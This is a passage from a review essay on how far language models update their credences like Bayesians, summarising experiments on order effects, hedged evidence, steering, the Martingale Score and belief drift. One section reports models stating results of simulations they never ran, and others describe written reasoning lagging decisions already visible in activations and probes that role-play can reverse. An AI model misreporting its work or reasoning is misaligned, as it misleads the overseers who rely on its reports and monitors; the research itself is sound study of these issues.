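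Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the order of examples affects a model's predictions and ask how much worse this makes them. They measure the extra log-loss, in bits, compared with an exact Bayesian predictor. Suppose the right probability is 0.6, and a model gives 0.5 with the examples in one order and 0.7 in another. The average of the two is exactly right, so all of the extra loss, about 0.03 bits per prediction, comes from using a single order. They prove that the expected extra loss is always the sum of the loss due to error in the averaged prediction and a loss, never negative, from using a single order.

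After 256 examples with two outcomes, the extra loss was 0.020 bits for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 0.011 bits for a 14-billion-parameter one. With that much data, almost any sensible method agrees with the Bayesian one, so short lists of examples are more informative. In a task with four outcomes, a predictor that copies the observed frequencies assigns zero probability to the three outcomes it hasn't seen after one example. The models gave unseen outcomes some probability, and their predictions, averaged over the order of the examples, were much closer to the Bayesian predictions than to the observed frequencies.

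Chlon and colleagues trace the order effects to positional encoding, the part of the input that marks each token's position. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on coin tosses, each with one of four kinds of positional encoding or with none. Reordering the tosses didn't change the predictions beyond rounding error in models without positional encoding. In the other models, the variance of the predictions across orders was between about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶.

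The network without positional encoding had zero sensitivity to order partly because it combined its inputs in a way that ignored their order. The other networks' sensitivity was tiny compared with the variance of about 0.005 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Positional encoding therefore makes order effects possible, but it doesn't explain why they are so much larger in a language model.

A developer can't simply remove it, either. When Chlon and colleagues restarted the position numbers at each example, the variance in Qwen fell by a factor of about 21, and its predictions became only slightly worse. But in a task designed so that the first example mattered, the same change raised the log-loss from 0.12 to 0.66.

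Sensitivity to order can increase the loss more with ordinary documents. On 3,059 factual questions with 3 to 60 passages of evidence each, averaging over several orders of the passages reduced the loss by 0.104 nats (units of natural logarithm) per token for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but by only 0.010 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

### Small networks that match exact posteriors

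We have good reason to expect a network trained on log-loss to make roughly Bayesian predictions. Suppose each training sequence comes from a hidden source, such as a coin with an unknown bias, and the sources are drawn from a fixed distribution. The predictor with the lowest average log-loss gives each next item its true probability given the items so far. A Bayesian who knew the distribution of sources and conditioned on the same items would make the same predictions. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) set out this argument in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* and tested whether real networks come close to these predictions.

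In one task, a secret code replaces each of 20 symbols with a different one from the same set. Once 15 replacements are known, each of the five remaining symbols should have a probability of 1/5 of replacing the next symbol. A transformer with 2.7 million parameters trained on only 100,000 of the roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes, so it could not have memorised the answers. It came within 0.0008 nats of the exact Bayesian probabilities on new symbols. A similar transformer came within about 0.0001 nats on a task that required tracking a hidden state as it changed. Simple feed-forward networks of similar size did far worse.

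Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, used transformers with 4,051 parameters. In each of three settings, a hidden cause has two possible values, and each of two visible effects matches it with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.8, one effect favors the matching value of the cause by 4 to 1. Two effects that agree favor it by 16 to 1, and two that disagree cancel out. As with virtual evidence, each effect adds or subtracts the same amount of log-odds.

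In one setting, the networks' training never included predicting the cause after both effects. The networks still did far better on these cases than a random baseline, though their average divergence from the exact answer was about ten times their overall average. Since the settings had no symbols in common, the networks must have carried over something from other settings about the roles symbols play.

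These networks were trained on the same kind of sequence they later had to predict. For a language model trained on the web, the hidden sources include authors, genres and topics. The argument from log-loss then implies that an ideal model would make Bayesian predictions about what somebody would write about the bridge, which may differ from the truth about the bridge.

### Language models and ordinary evidence

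Imran and colleagues tested whether models update as their own probabilities imply they should. For pairs of rival hypotheses, they calculated a likelihood ratio from the probability each model assigned to the text of some evidence under each hypothesis. They then compared the logarithm of this ratio with the change in the model's log-odds after it read the evidence. The correlation ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a 15-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and it rose with model size in nearly every comparison within a model family.

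Yet every model changed its odds too little. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the log odds changed on average by 0.46 times the expected amount. At that rate, the commuter who sees snow, which has a likelihood ratio of 8, would respond as if the ratio were 2.6. Her credence in a late train would rise from 0.20 to 0.39 instead of 0.67.

Part of this under-reaction may come from how it was measured. Models under-reacted more when the text of the evidence was less probable, and a text can be improbable because of its wording as well as its content. Imran and colleagues also tested only pretrained models without further training, none larger than 15 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

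A model that follows Bayes' theorem need not reach better conclusions. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways of having a model combine evidence with its prior. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates. Others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, and these often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation. They infer that the models' probabilities for the evidence are wrong.

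Suppose two newspapers carry the same agency story, and a model treats them as independent sources, each with a likelihood ratio of 4:1. Exact calculation from those likelihoods gives 16:1. A rule of thumb that largely ignores the second newspaper gives about 4:1, which is right because both newspapers carry the same story. Consistency with the model's own likelihoods is therefore a poor goal if those likelihoods are bad.

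Filbry, Melo and Gal avoided that problem in *From Prompts to Posteriors* by stating all the likelihoods in the prompt. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, gave the model a prior and the exact statistics, and asked for new probabilities after each result. When newer models didn't write out their reasoning, they often picked the most likely class but gave it a probability that was much too high or too low. When their updates were used to choose experiments, the final probability of the true class was, on average, at least 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian program achieved.

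With reasoning turned on, the newer models' answers were almost exact regardless of how many results they had seen, and the remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes. In a harder version, the likelihoods had no simple formula and had to be estimated by simulation. Models that could only reason in text recognised this, but reported the results of simulations they had never run. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and its answers matched the Bayesian program's.

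A model that reasons its way to the right posterior has applied Bayes' theorem to the numbers it was given. A person with poor intuitive judgement can do the same with pen and paper. The experiment shows that models can calculate a Bayesian update when the problem is fully specified, but not that they would do so unprompted, or that they update in the same way when they read a news report with no stated likelihoods.

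The same experiments showed that how often a model's probabilities break the probability axioms can depend on whether it gives them in one chat or several, which matters for measuring credences. When models gave probabilities for related events in separate chats, their answers broke the axioms more than half the time for almost every model and axiom. In a single chat, where each model could refer to its earlier answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10 per cent of cases and a Gemma 4 model in one case out of 30.

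#### Training a model to update

Developers can also train a model to update well without writing out the calculation. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes a task in which an assistant recommends flights to a user whose preferences it doesn't know. In each of five rounds, it recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. A program that applied Bayes' theorem to the user's choices recommended the right flight 81 per cent of the time, much more often than ordinary language models did.

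*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compares two fine-tuned copies of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. One was trained on the Bayesian program's recommendations, including its mistakes, and the other on the user's true choices. The first matched the program 84 per cent of the time and the second 69 per cent, while the original model was near chance. Reordering the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either. A likely reason for the gap is that the program's recommendation depends only on the evidence so far, whereas the true choice also depends on preferences that nobody could have inferred yet.

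Tsvilodub and colleagues then used probes to read each copy's estimate of the user's preferences from its activations, and used these estimates in an exact calculation. This raised agreement with the program by only 2 points for the first copy but by 9 for the second, whose activations evidently contained information it wasn't using.

They also edited the activations to insert a particular preference, such as a liking for cheap flights. The first copy's recommendations then changed or stayed the same when the program's would have, with a balanced accuracy of 0.77. For the second copy, the balanced accuracy was 0.52, about chance. So the first copy used its estimates, at least in part. The result covers one narrow task, so it doesn't show that such training makes a model update well on news reports.

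### Hedged reports and doubtful sources

Much of what a model reads comes from people who may be wrong, so it should give doubtful reports less weight without ignoring them. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) uses an example with two urns. In the first, 90 per cent of the chips are red, and in the second, 90 per cent are blue. Someone who draws a red chip herself has evidence of 9:1 for the first urn. If she only hears "red" from a reporter who is truthful 80 per cent of the time, the report has probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 if the chip came from the first urn and 0.26 if it came from the second, which is evidence of about 2.8:1. Even if the first urn held only red chips and the second only blue, the report would favour the first urn by only 4:1.

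Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o respond to evidence of varying quality. The models answered questions after reading different passages and stated their confidence. These are GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions:

| Passage in the prompt | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | 0.730 |
| Correct evidence | 0.986 | 0.915 |
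| Correct evidence plus statements that contradict it | 0.977 | 0.905 |
| The right answer, reached by luck or a bad argument | 0.902 | 0.880 |
| Evidence for a wrong answer | 0.875 | 0.675 |
| Evidence about a different question | 0.861 | 0.700 |

An irrelevant passage caused the largest fall in confidence, though it should have left confidence unchanged. Passages from a completely different field had less effect. Contradictory statements hardly reduced confidence if the correct evidence was also present. These figures are a limited guide to belief change, because each one is the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave. If a misleading passage changes the answer, the before and after figures are for two different propositions.

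Kim and colleagues also varied the strength of the evidence for the right answer, for example by attributing it to an authoritative source or an anonymous post, or to a controlled experiment or a casual witness. Stronger evidence raised the models' stated confidence and made their repeated answers agree more often, but it didn't reliably raise the probabilities of the answer tokens. Whether a model appears to take reliability into account can therefore depend on how a researcher measures its credence.

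*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tests models in a setting where the right size of the update is known. A model answers a question with four options after a hint from a source with a stated accuracy r. If the source's errors fall equally on the three wrong options, the hint should multiply the odds on the option it names by 3r/(1 − r). A hint from a source with 70 per cent accuracy should therefore multiply the odds by 7, and one from a source with 25 per cent accuracy, which is no better than guessing, should leave them unchanged. Below 25 per cent, the hint is evidence against the option. Yet a Qwen and a Gemma model both moved towards the hinted option on average even when the stated accuracy was at or below 25 per cent.

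The wording of a claim carries some usable information about its strength. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) describes a system that estimates reliability from phrasing alone. It gave confidently worded statements an average reliability of 0.95 and hedged ones 0.23. But a confident liar would easily fool such a system, and in one experimental condition, the hedged statement is the true one.

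*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) compares how models respond to the same information presented as a fact and as somebody's claim. For instance, a prompt might state that the ground is wet and people are holding umbrellas, and ask the model for the probability that it has rained. The prompt then adds that there is a water-splashing festival nearby, which should lower that probability. One version introduces the new sentence with "Here is something else you learned" and the other with "Someone said that". Jhang tested 15 model set-ups, including several from 2026, on pairs of sentences that human annotators marked as strengthening or weakening a hypothesis.

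All 15 moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points. The hearsay version moved 13 of them reliably less, by 2 to 9 points. Hearsay also made movement in the wrong direction more common in the set-ups where Jhang reports reversals. The annotators marked only directions, so we don't know how much smaller the movements should have been for hearsay.

Knowing which real sources to trust seems to be harder. According to Jhang, *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models distinguish reliable from unreliable sources little better than chance, and depend about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability. Jhang also cites an experiment in which models preferred institutional sources to social media, but repeating the less credible claim several times reversed that preference. Garber's problem of repeated glimpses therefore also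 arises in the context window.

### A test of rigidity

None of these experiments tests whether a model responds to a hedged report as Jeffrey's rule requires. That test would take five measurements. Let E be "it snowed overnight" and A be "the train will be late", and suppose a model has the commuter's credences.

1. Measure the credence in E, which is 0.24.
2. Measure the credence in A given E and given not-E, which are 0.67 and 0.05.
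3. Measure the credence in A directly. It should be 0.24 × 0.67 + 0.76 × 0.05, or about 0.20. If it isn't, the credences didn't fit together in the first place.
4. Add a hedged report, such as "A neighbour without her glasses thinks it snowed", and measure the credence in E again. Suppose it is now 0.70.
5. Measure the new credence in A. Jeffrey's rule predicts 0.70 × 0.67 + 0.30 × 0.05, or about 0.48.

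If the new credence in A is 0.60 instead, the researcher should measure the two conditional credences again with the report still in the prompt. If they are now 0.83 and 0.05, the new credences are coherent, but rigidity has failed because the report has changed the model's credence in A given snow. If they are still 0.67 and 0.05, rigidity has held but the new credences are incoherent.

Whatever the model's new credence in E, Jeffrey's rule makes its new credence in a late train a weighted average of 0.67 and 0.05, which has to lie between them. A credence of 0.75 would therefore contradict the rule on this partition.

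The researcher should also include a report for which rigidity should fail. If the neighbour thinks the snow is up to the door handles, the probability of a late train given snow should rise, as in Yablo's objection. A model whose conditional credences stayed the same would be failing to use the information about the snow's depth.

All five measurements need to use the same method. "Suppose that it snowed" and a weather bulletin reporting snow may lead to different answers, though both are ways of measuring a credence given E. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (2024) found that a model can answer a probability question correctly while its next-token probabilities don't reflect the answer. The measurements also need separate chats, because in a single chat a reasoning model could work out Jeffrey's average from its earlier answers,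 which would test only its arithmetic. But answers from separate chats are often incoherent, so the researcher would need many paraphrases of each question to tell a failure of rigidity from noise.

Nobody seems to have published the full test for a language model, although parts of it exist. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) checks whether a model's credences average correctly at one time, which is close to the third step. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) uses prompts that give a source's past accuracy as 95 or 55 per cent, and these could serve as the hedged report. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) applies Jeffrey's rule to a medical classifier by averaging the risk in each possible condition, weighted by the classifier's probabilities. According to the paper, a new scan may change a patient's risk even if the condition is known, and good calibration doesn't rule this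 out.

Jhang's experiment comes closest. A plain statement of E should raise the credence in E nearly to 1, and a credible report of E should raise it only part of the way. By Jeffrey's rule, the report should then move the credence in A in the same direction as the plain statement does, but by less, and on average it did.

The reversals are harder to explain. Either the conditional credences changed, or "someone said that" made the models less confident in the reported sentence, which could happen if the phrase often introduces rumours in their training text. Asking each model how likely the reported sentence is to be true would help distinguish these explanations.

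### Steering: a shift with no evidence

Activation steering edits a model's activations while it processes a prompt, which changes its predictions without adding any text that could count as evidence. Researchers usually run the model on two contrasting sets of text, such as harmful and harmless requests, and subtract one set's average activations from the other's. Adding a multiple of the resulting vector to the model's activations on later prompts shifts its output towards one side of the contrast.

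Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose one formula for steering and for examples in the context. They asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 whether it would say various things that fit a persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. Before each question, they put up to 128 examples of the persona's answers in the prompt, and they varied the strength of the steering. In their model, the log-odds of an answer in keeping with the persona are

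b + a m + γ N^(1−α)

Here b is the starting log-odds, m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of examples, and a, γ and α are constants fitted to the data. Steering changes the prior by a fixed amount, and the examples add evidence to it. To see how the two combine, take invented values of b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, with steering that adds 2:

| Examples in the prompt | Probability without steering | Probability with steering |
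|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

With the steering, the persona becomes more likely than not after 16 examples instead of 36. Near that point, a small change in the number of examples or the steering strength has a large effect on behaviour. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, averaged over five personas.

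Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a change in the prior because its effect doesn't depend on the examples. But the formula only adds terms, so it would fit equally well if we called the steering virtual evidence. In the invented case, that evidence would have a strength of exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1. Diaconis and Zabell's theorem implies that some hidden proposition could have justified such a shift, but we know the model learned no such proposition, because a researcher added a vector. So a good fit to a Bayesian formula doesn't show that evidence caused or justified a change in credence.

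With α above zero, each further example raises the log-odds by less than the one before. In the textbook case, where the examples are independent and equally informative, the log-odds would rise in proportion to N. The smaller increases could be reasonable if the examples resemble one another, or they could be the same under-reaction that Imran and colleagues found.

The "belief" in this formula is also unusual, because it is a tendency to answer as a certain persona would, which needn't affect the model's credence in any claim about the world. The formula includes only the persona and its absence, so we can't use it to tell whether steering is rigid. A vector meant to make the model answer like a narcissist might also change what the model infers about narcissists, or about the trains.

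## How credences move during the model's own reasoning and long interactions

A model's credence can change as it writes out its reasoning, even without a new document or a change to its weights. The model conditions on its own words, since each token it writes is added to the string, but a sentence it writes about a bridge provides no new observation of the bridge. Radical probabilism and logical induction are most relevant here because both allow credences to change through thought alone. Both constrain the pattern of changes, mainly through the martingale property, which logical induction imposes only in the limit. Neither specifies how a particular thought should change a credence.

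If a model samples each token from its own probabilities, its chance of ending the run with "yes" has this property automatically, as does its prediction for a single future coin toss. Researchers usually measure the probability that the model would say "yes" if it had to answer immediately instead. Asked whether 391 is prime, a model might say "yes" with probability 0.7 if it answers immediately, but end 95 out of 100 reasoned attempts with "no". The two probabilities are for different strings, so next-token prediction doesn't make them agree.

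A single fall in credence like this needn't be irrational. Someone without time to do the division can reasonably have a credence of 0.7 and be unlucky in how the division turns out. It is more worrying if, over thousands of questions, the starting credence predicts which way reasoning will move it. A trader in a logical induction market could then buy before the model reasons and sell afterwards, making unlimited profit from an endless supply of such questions.

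### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, look for this pattern with a regression. They have a model reason step by step about many questions, estimate its credence before and after each step, and fit the line

change in credence = M × starting credence + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score. A positive slope means that reasoning favours the side the model already leaned towards, which they call belief entrenchment. With M = 0.1, the average change from a step of reasoning is 0.04 higher for a credence of 0.7 than for one of 0.3. If credences of 0.5 don't change on average, a credence of 0.7 would rise to 0.72 after one step and about 0.82 after five.

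The questions came from prediction sites, from a forum where people invite others to change their minds (r/ChangeMyView), and from a machine learning conference, where the model had to judge from the abstract and reviews whether a paper would get in. He and colleagues tested six models with three system prompts in each domain. In 51 of the 54 combinations the slope was positive. Without any system prompt, the slopes were:

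| Model | Forecasting | r/ChangeMyView | Paper review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

Only GPT-4o's forecasting slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero. DeepSeek R1, trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, was significantly less entrenched overall than the other models, so the figures may overstate the problem for the reasoning models of 2026.

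Instructions made surprisingly little difference. Prompting the model to be critical of its own opinion gave an average slope of 0.072 across all domains and both styles of reasoning, while prompting it to argue only for what it already believed gave 0.082. The three negative slopes all came from paper review under the second prompt, although that instruction should have the opposite effect.

Having a model debate a copy of itself removed any significant slope in forecasting, but in paper review 11 of the 18 debate set-ups still had significant positive slopes, some above 0.2.

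He and colleagues also compared the slope with accuracy, measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and answering 0.5 to every question scores 0.25. In step-by-step forecasting, their fitted line gives a score slightly below 0.25 for a set-up with zero slope and above 0.25 for one with a slope of 0.04. This is a correlation across set-ups, so it doesn't show that flattening the slope would improve the forecasts. They concede that they didn't establish the link for paper review, where acceptance decisions are a noisy standard of truth.

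In the same experiments, reasoning moved credences slightly towards the truth on average. More reasoning can make a model more accurate while violating the martingale property. Suppose a model starts at 0.6 on questions where the answer is yes 80 per cent of the time, and at 0.4 on questions where it is yes 20 per cent of the time. If reasoning moves every 0.6 to 0.8 and every 0.4 to 0.2, the Brier score improves from 0.20 to 0.16, but the changes are perfectly predictable from the starting credences, and the slope is 2. The error in this case was in the starting credences, which were too close to 0.5. As in the forgotten lunch example, a conflict between two credences doesn't show which one is wrong.

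A bookmaker can also exploit a shift in credences when the slope, M, is zero. If every credence rose by 0.1 whatever its starting value, M would be zero because the regression would put the whole shift into the constant, but the shift would be just as easy to exploit.

There is also a question about whose credence this is. He and colleagues had GPT-4o read each chain of reasoning and fill in a probability after every step, "as an independent third-party observer". Other models and two human readers gave probabilities that correlated with GPT-4o's at between 0.72 and 0.88, so the numbers aren't a quirk of one judge. But all these readers saw only the text, and a positive slope might partly reflect how one-sided prose affects whoever reads it. (Errors in measuring the starting credence can distort the slope too, as the next section explains.)

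### Text that lags behind the answer

A model's final answer can sometimes be predicted from its activations well before its text reaches a conclusion. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At each point in the reasoning, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the activations so far, used a forced-answer prompt to cut the reasoning short and ask the model to choose, and had a second language model read the text and report whether it had reached a conclusion.

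On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly need recall, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start, while the text reader caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared the rates at which the probe and the text reader improved. For R1, the rates differed by 0.417 on MMLU-Redux but by only 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the datasets was smaller for GPT-OSS, with differences of 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

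On many easy questions, then, the model didn't reach its answer through the written deliberation. A judge who estimated credences from the text would record a gradual rise even though the activations already indicated the answer. The hard questions are much closer to the case logical induction describes, because the models had all the information at the beginning but needed computation to use it. Models backtracked or announced a sudden realisation almost only in responses where the probe also found a large shift, though not reliably at the same step.

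A probe that predicts a model's answer may be detecting the candidate the model is about to name rather than a belief. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) examined activations from just before a model names a wrong candidate during its reasoning. In a small Qwen model working on artificial puzzles, one probe identified the candidate about to be named 97 per cent of the time. Another probe, trained on the same activations to predict the final answer, was right 22 per cent of the time, compared with about 19 per cent for guessing. If the candidate about to be named had also been the final answer, the first probe's success would have looked like early knowledge of that answer.

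But when another Qwen model answered MMLU questions with its reasoning turned on, a probe that could draw on the whole chain of reasoning predicted the final answer much better than the next candidate. This set-up is closer to the one in *Reasoning Theater*, so the puzzle result doesn't undermine Boppana and colleagues' main finding. Han and colleagues changed the model, the task and the type of probe together, so they can't tell which change made the difference.

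### Asking the same question a hundred times

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, removed the reasoning. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a multiple-choice question and told it to list 100 answers, one letter per line. Each letter was supposed to be an independent draw from the model's probabilities for the options. Because each answer is a single token, they could compute the model's exact probabilities for each line instead of estimating them from samples.

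If the model drew every line from one fixed set of credences, its average probabilities for the first line would match those for the twentieth. On a question from CSQA, a test of common sense, they drifted for about five lines and then settled. (This is the stricter requirement that Falck and colleagues tested with coin tosses.)

Kim and colleagues found two ways to reduce the drift. One was to ask the question separately five times, without any instruction to repeat, and put those five answers in the prompt as seeds. The other was to fine-tune the model so that its probabilities for early lines matched those for slightly later ones. Each helped, and the two together worked best. The effects on accuracy were less straightforward:

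| Llama-3.1-8B, percentage correct | TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single direct question | 61.2 | 80.5 | 78.0 |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 46.0 | 62.6 | 50.0 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 61.2 | 80.7 | 78.0 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 62.2 | 80.5 | 77.0 |

Without seeds, the model settled on much worse answers than it gives when asked once. A 32-billion-parameter OLMo model showed a similar pattern, answering 56 per cent of CSQA questions correctly without seeds and 75 per cent with five. A model can therefore settle on an answer without converging to a value that the evidence justifies.

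The prompt tells the model not to take its earlier lines into account, so the repeated lines aren't reconsiderations of its answer either. A model that followed the prompt perfectly wouldn't drift. Some of the drift, and perhaps some of the lost accuracy, may come from how the model interprets an instruction to produce random letters.

Calibration didn't improve steadily as the drift shrank. On CSQA, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.107 for the single direct question, 0.197 with five seeds, and 0.067 after fine-tuning with five seeds. Kim and colleagues say the martingale property is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian inference, and note that their training stabilises a belief whether or not it is true.

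Pólya's urn illustrates the difference between stability and justification. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it along with another of the same colour. The chance of drawing red starts at 1/2 and moves to 2/3 after a red draw or 1/3 after a blue one, so its expected value after the first draw is still 1/2. At every later draw, the expected new chance also equals the current one. The chance of red eventually settles down, but it can settle anywhere between 0 and 1, depending mostly on the first few draws.

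A model that treated each of its own answers as a report from a new witness would behave the same way. Its credences would satisfy the martingale property throughout, but they might settle at 0.9 for option A in one run and 0.2 in another even though the model had learned nothing about the question.

A longer list of stable answers couldn't show that a model meets the logical induction criterion, because the model could still behave in any way afterwards. No finite record can show that a model fails the criterion either, so the early drift doesn't count against the model, and positive Martingale Scores on a few hundred questions are only evidence of a pattern that would be exploitable if it continued.

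Kim and colleagues have begun to extend the method to written reasoning. They had the 32-billion-parameter model write a series of complete solutions to each of 50 mathematics problems and 50 science problems, then compared the average internal representation of each solution with that of the solution five places later. The averages differed most at the start and became more alike later in the series. This suggests a similar settling-in period, though the comparison doesn't measure the model's credence in an answer.

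### Long conversations and long documents

In ordinary use, a model's context mixes its own words with other people's. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a set of questions, gave them a task that filled the context with text, then asked the questions again. Some tasks were ten-round conversations about safety and moral dilemmas, in which two models debated or one tried to persuade the other. In others, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about a political figure, or researched the topic online, before answering political questions. Geng and colleagues also measured behaviour by giving the model a job in which its choice of tool implied a position.

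The table shows the percentage of answers that changed sides, first for stated beliefs and then for behaviour. The persuasion figures are for attempts based on factual information.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
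| GPT-OSS 120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

These switches are not changes in credence, since a model with a credence of 0.5 that samples its answers would switch sides half the time if asked twice, while a fall from 0.95 to 0.60 might produce few switches. A second measure, agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, is more informative. After debates, GPT-5 had moved an average of 29 points away from the side it started on, and Claude Sonnet 4 had moved 19. Stated beliefs mostly changed in the early rounds of persuasion, but behaviour kept changing as the conversation grew longer.

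It is hard to tell how much of this movement was reasonable, because moral and political questions have no agreed answers and the strength of the arguments is unknown. Comparing persuasion techniques helps a little. The opinions of high-status people can be evidence, but it would be odd if they were nearly as strong as facts, so a model responding mainly to evidence should change sides much more often when given factual information. GPT-5 changed sides in 72.7 per cent of cases when given factual information and in 64.4 per cent when told what high-status people think. GPT-OSS changed sides in 24.4 per cent of cases under either technique.

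Reading moved the models' stated beliefs towards the politics of the text. By the martingale property, a model that can predict from the title that a book will make it more conservative should either have shifted already or have learned to discount one-sided books. Geng and colleagues didn't ask the models to forecast their own changes, so we don't know whether the models could have predicted these shifts.

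Geng and colleagues tried to separate the effect of information from that of framing. For three conservative and three progressive texts, they blanked out the sentences most relevant to each of ten survey questions. Grok 4 changed sides in 90 per cent of cases after reading the full conservative texts, and in 83 to 90 per cent after the deletions. Geng and colleagues conclude that the shifts come mainly from the broader framing of the text. But Grok 4 also changed sides in 87 to 90 per cent of cases when given only the relevant sentences, if there were at least 50 of them. Either part of the text was enough by itself, so the test can't show which part caused the shifts when both were present. It also used only 30 answers per condition.

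Probes don't easily solve these problems, because the meaning of a probe's output can change during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 to separate true from false answers to basic questions. The training data included prompts that told the model to give the opposite of the right answer, so that the probe wouldn't just track what the model was about to say. They then replayed a conversation in which an AI system discusses its own consciousness. The probe still worked on basic science, but its classifications reversed on questions about the topic of the conversation, such as whether the model has subjective experiences.

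Gemma hadn't written the conversation, so the reversal didn't depend on the model's own reasoning. A story clearly presented as science fiction had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the conversation cues the model to play a role, and that its representations follow the role. If so, the probe might be detecting what counts as true for the character. An overseer who calibrated the probe at the start of the conversation could mistake the reversal for a change in what the model believes about the world.

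### Drift when the strength of the evidence is known

To call a change unsupported, a researcher needs some idea of how much change the evidence supports. This is easiest to judge when the evidence supports no change. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, had models secretly pick one of ten numbers and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, they copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which number it had picked, so its reply never entered the main conversation.

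GPT-4o's pick changed on 43 per cent of turns. DeepSeek V3.1's changed on 38 per cent, rising to 54 per cent with reasoning turned on. For every model, almost every game included at least one change. When the ten options were things instead of numbers, GPT-4o's rate fell to 23 per cent. Yet a judge model found no contradictions in GPT-4o's answers, because GPT-4o could change its pick and remain consistent as long as the new pick fitted its earlier answers.

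No evidence supports these changes, but they are a special case because, when the transcript doesn't contain the choice, the model has to produce it again each time, with no fact about the world for it to match. A model could be steady about the capital of Australia and still fail this test. Fine-tuning a Qwen model to keep its probabilities close to those at its first pick cut the rate of change from 37 to 14 per cent, but every game still contained a contradiction, so stability and consistency evidently need separate training.

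*BeliefShift* by Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026) is a benchmark of 2,400 series of conversations, 60 per cent of them synthetic, in which a user's opinions develop over 10 to 50 sessions. It compares sessions in which the user meets new evidence with sessions in which they don't. A model reads the transcripts and estimates the user's opinions, so the benchmark tests how well the model follows the user's beliefs and doesn't measure the model's own credences.

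The benchmark's Evidence Sensitivity Index is the share of sessions with evidence in which the model's estimate moves appreciably, minus the share of sessions without evidence in which it does. A model that revised its estimate in 80 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second would score 0.5. With access to earlier sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63, GPT-4o 0.42 and the smallest Llama 3 model 0.19. The same subtraction would work well for a model's own credences.

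The benchmark's separate score for resisting drift is less convincing. It compares the direction of the model's change with the direction of the user's, and if the user's opinion doesn't change, the model gets a perfect score however far its estimate moves. The tested models also read conversations that already existed, so they couldn't have nudged the users towards new opinions, although Myakala and colleagues describe low scores as a sign that models do this.

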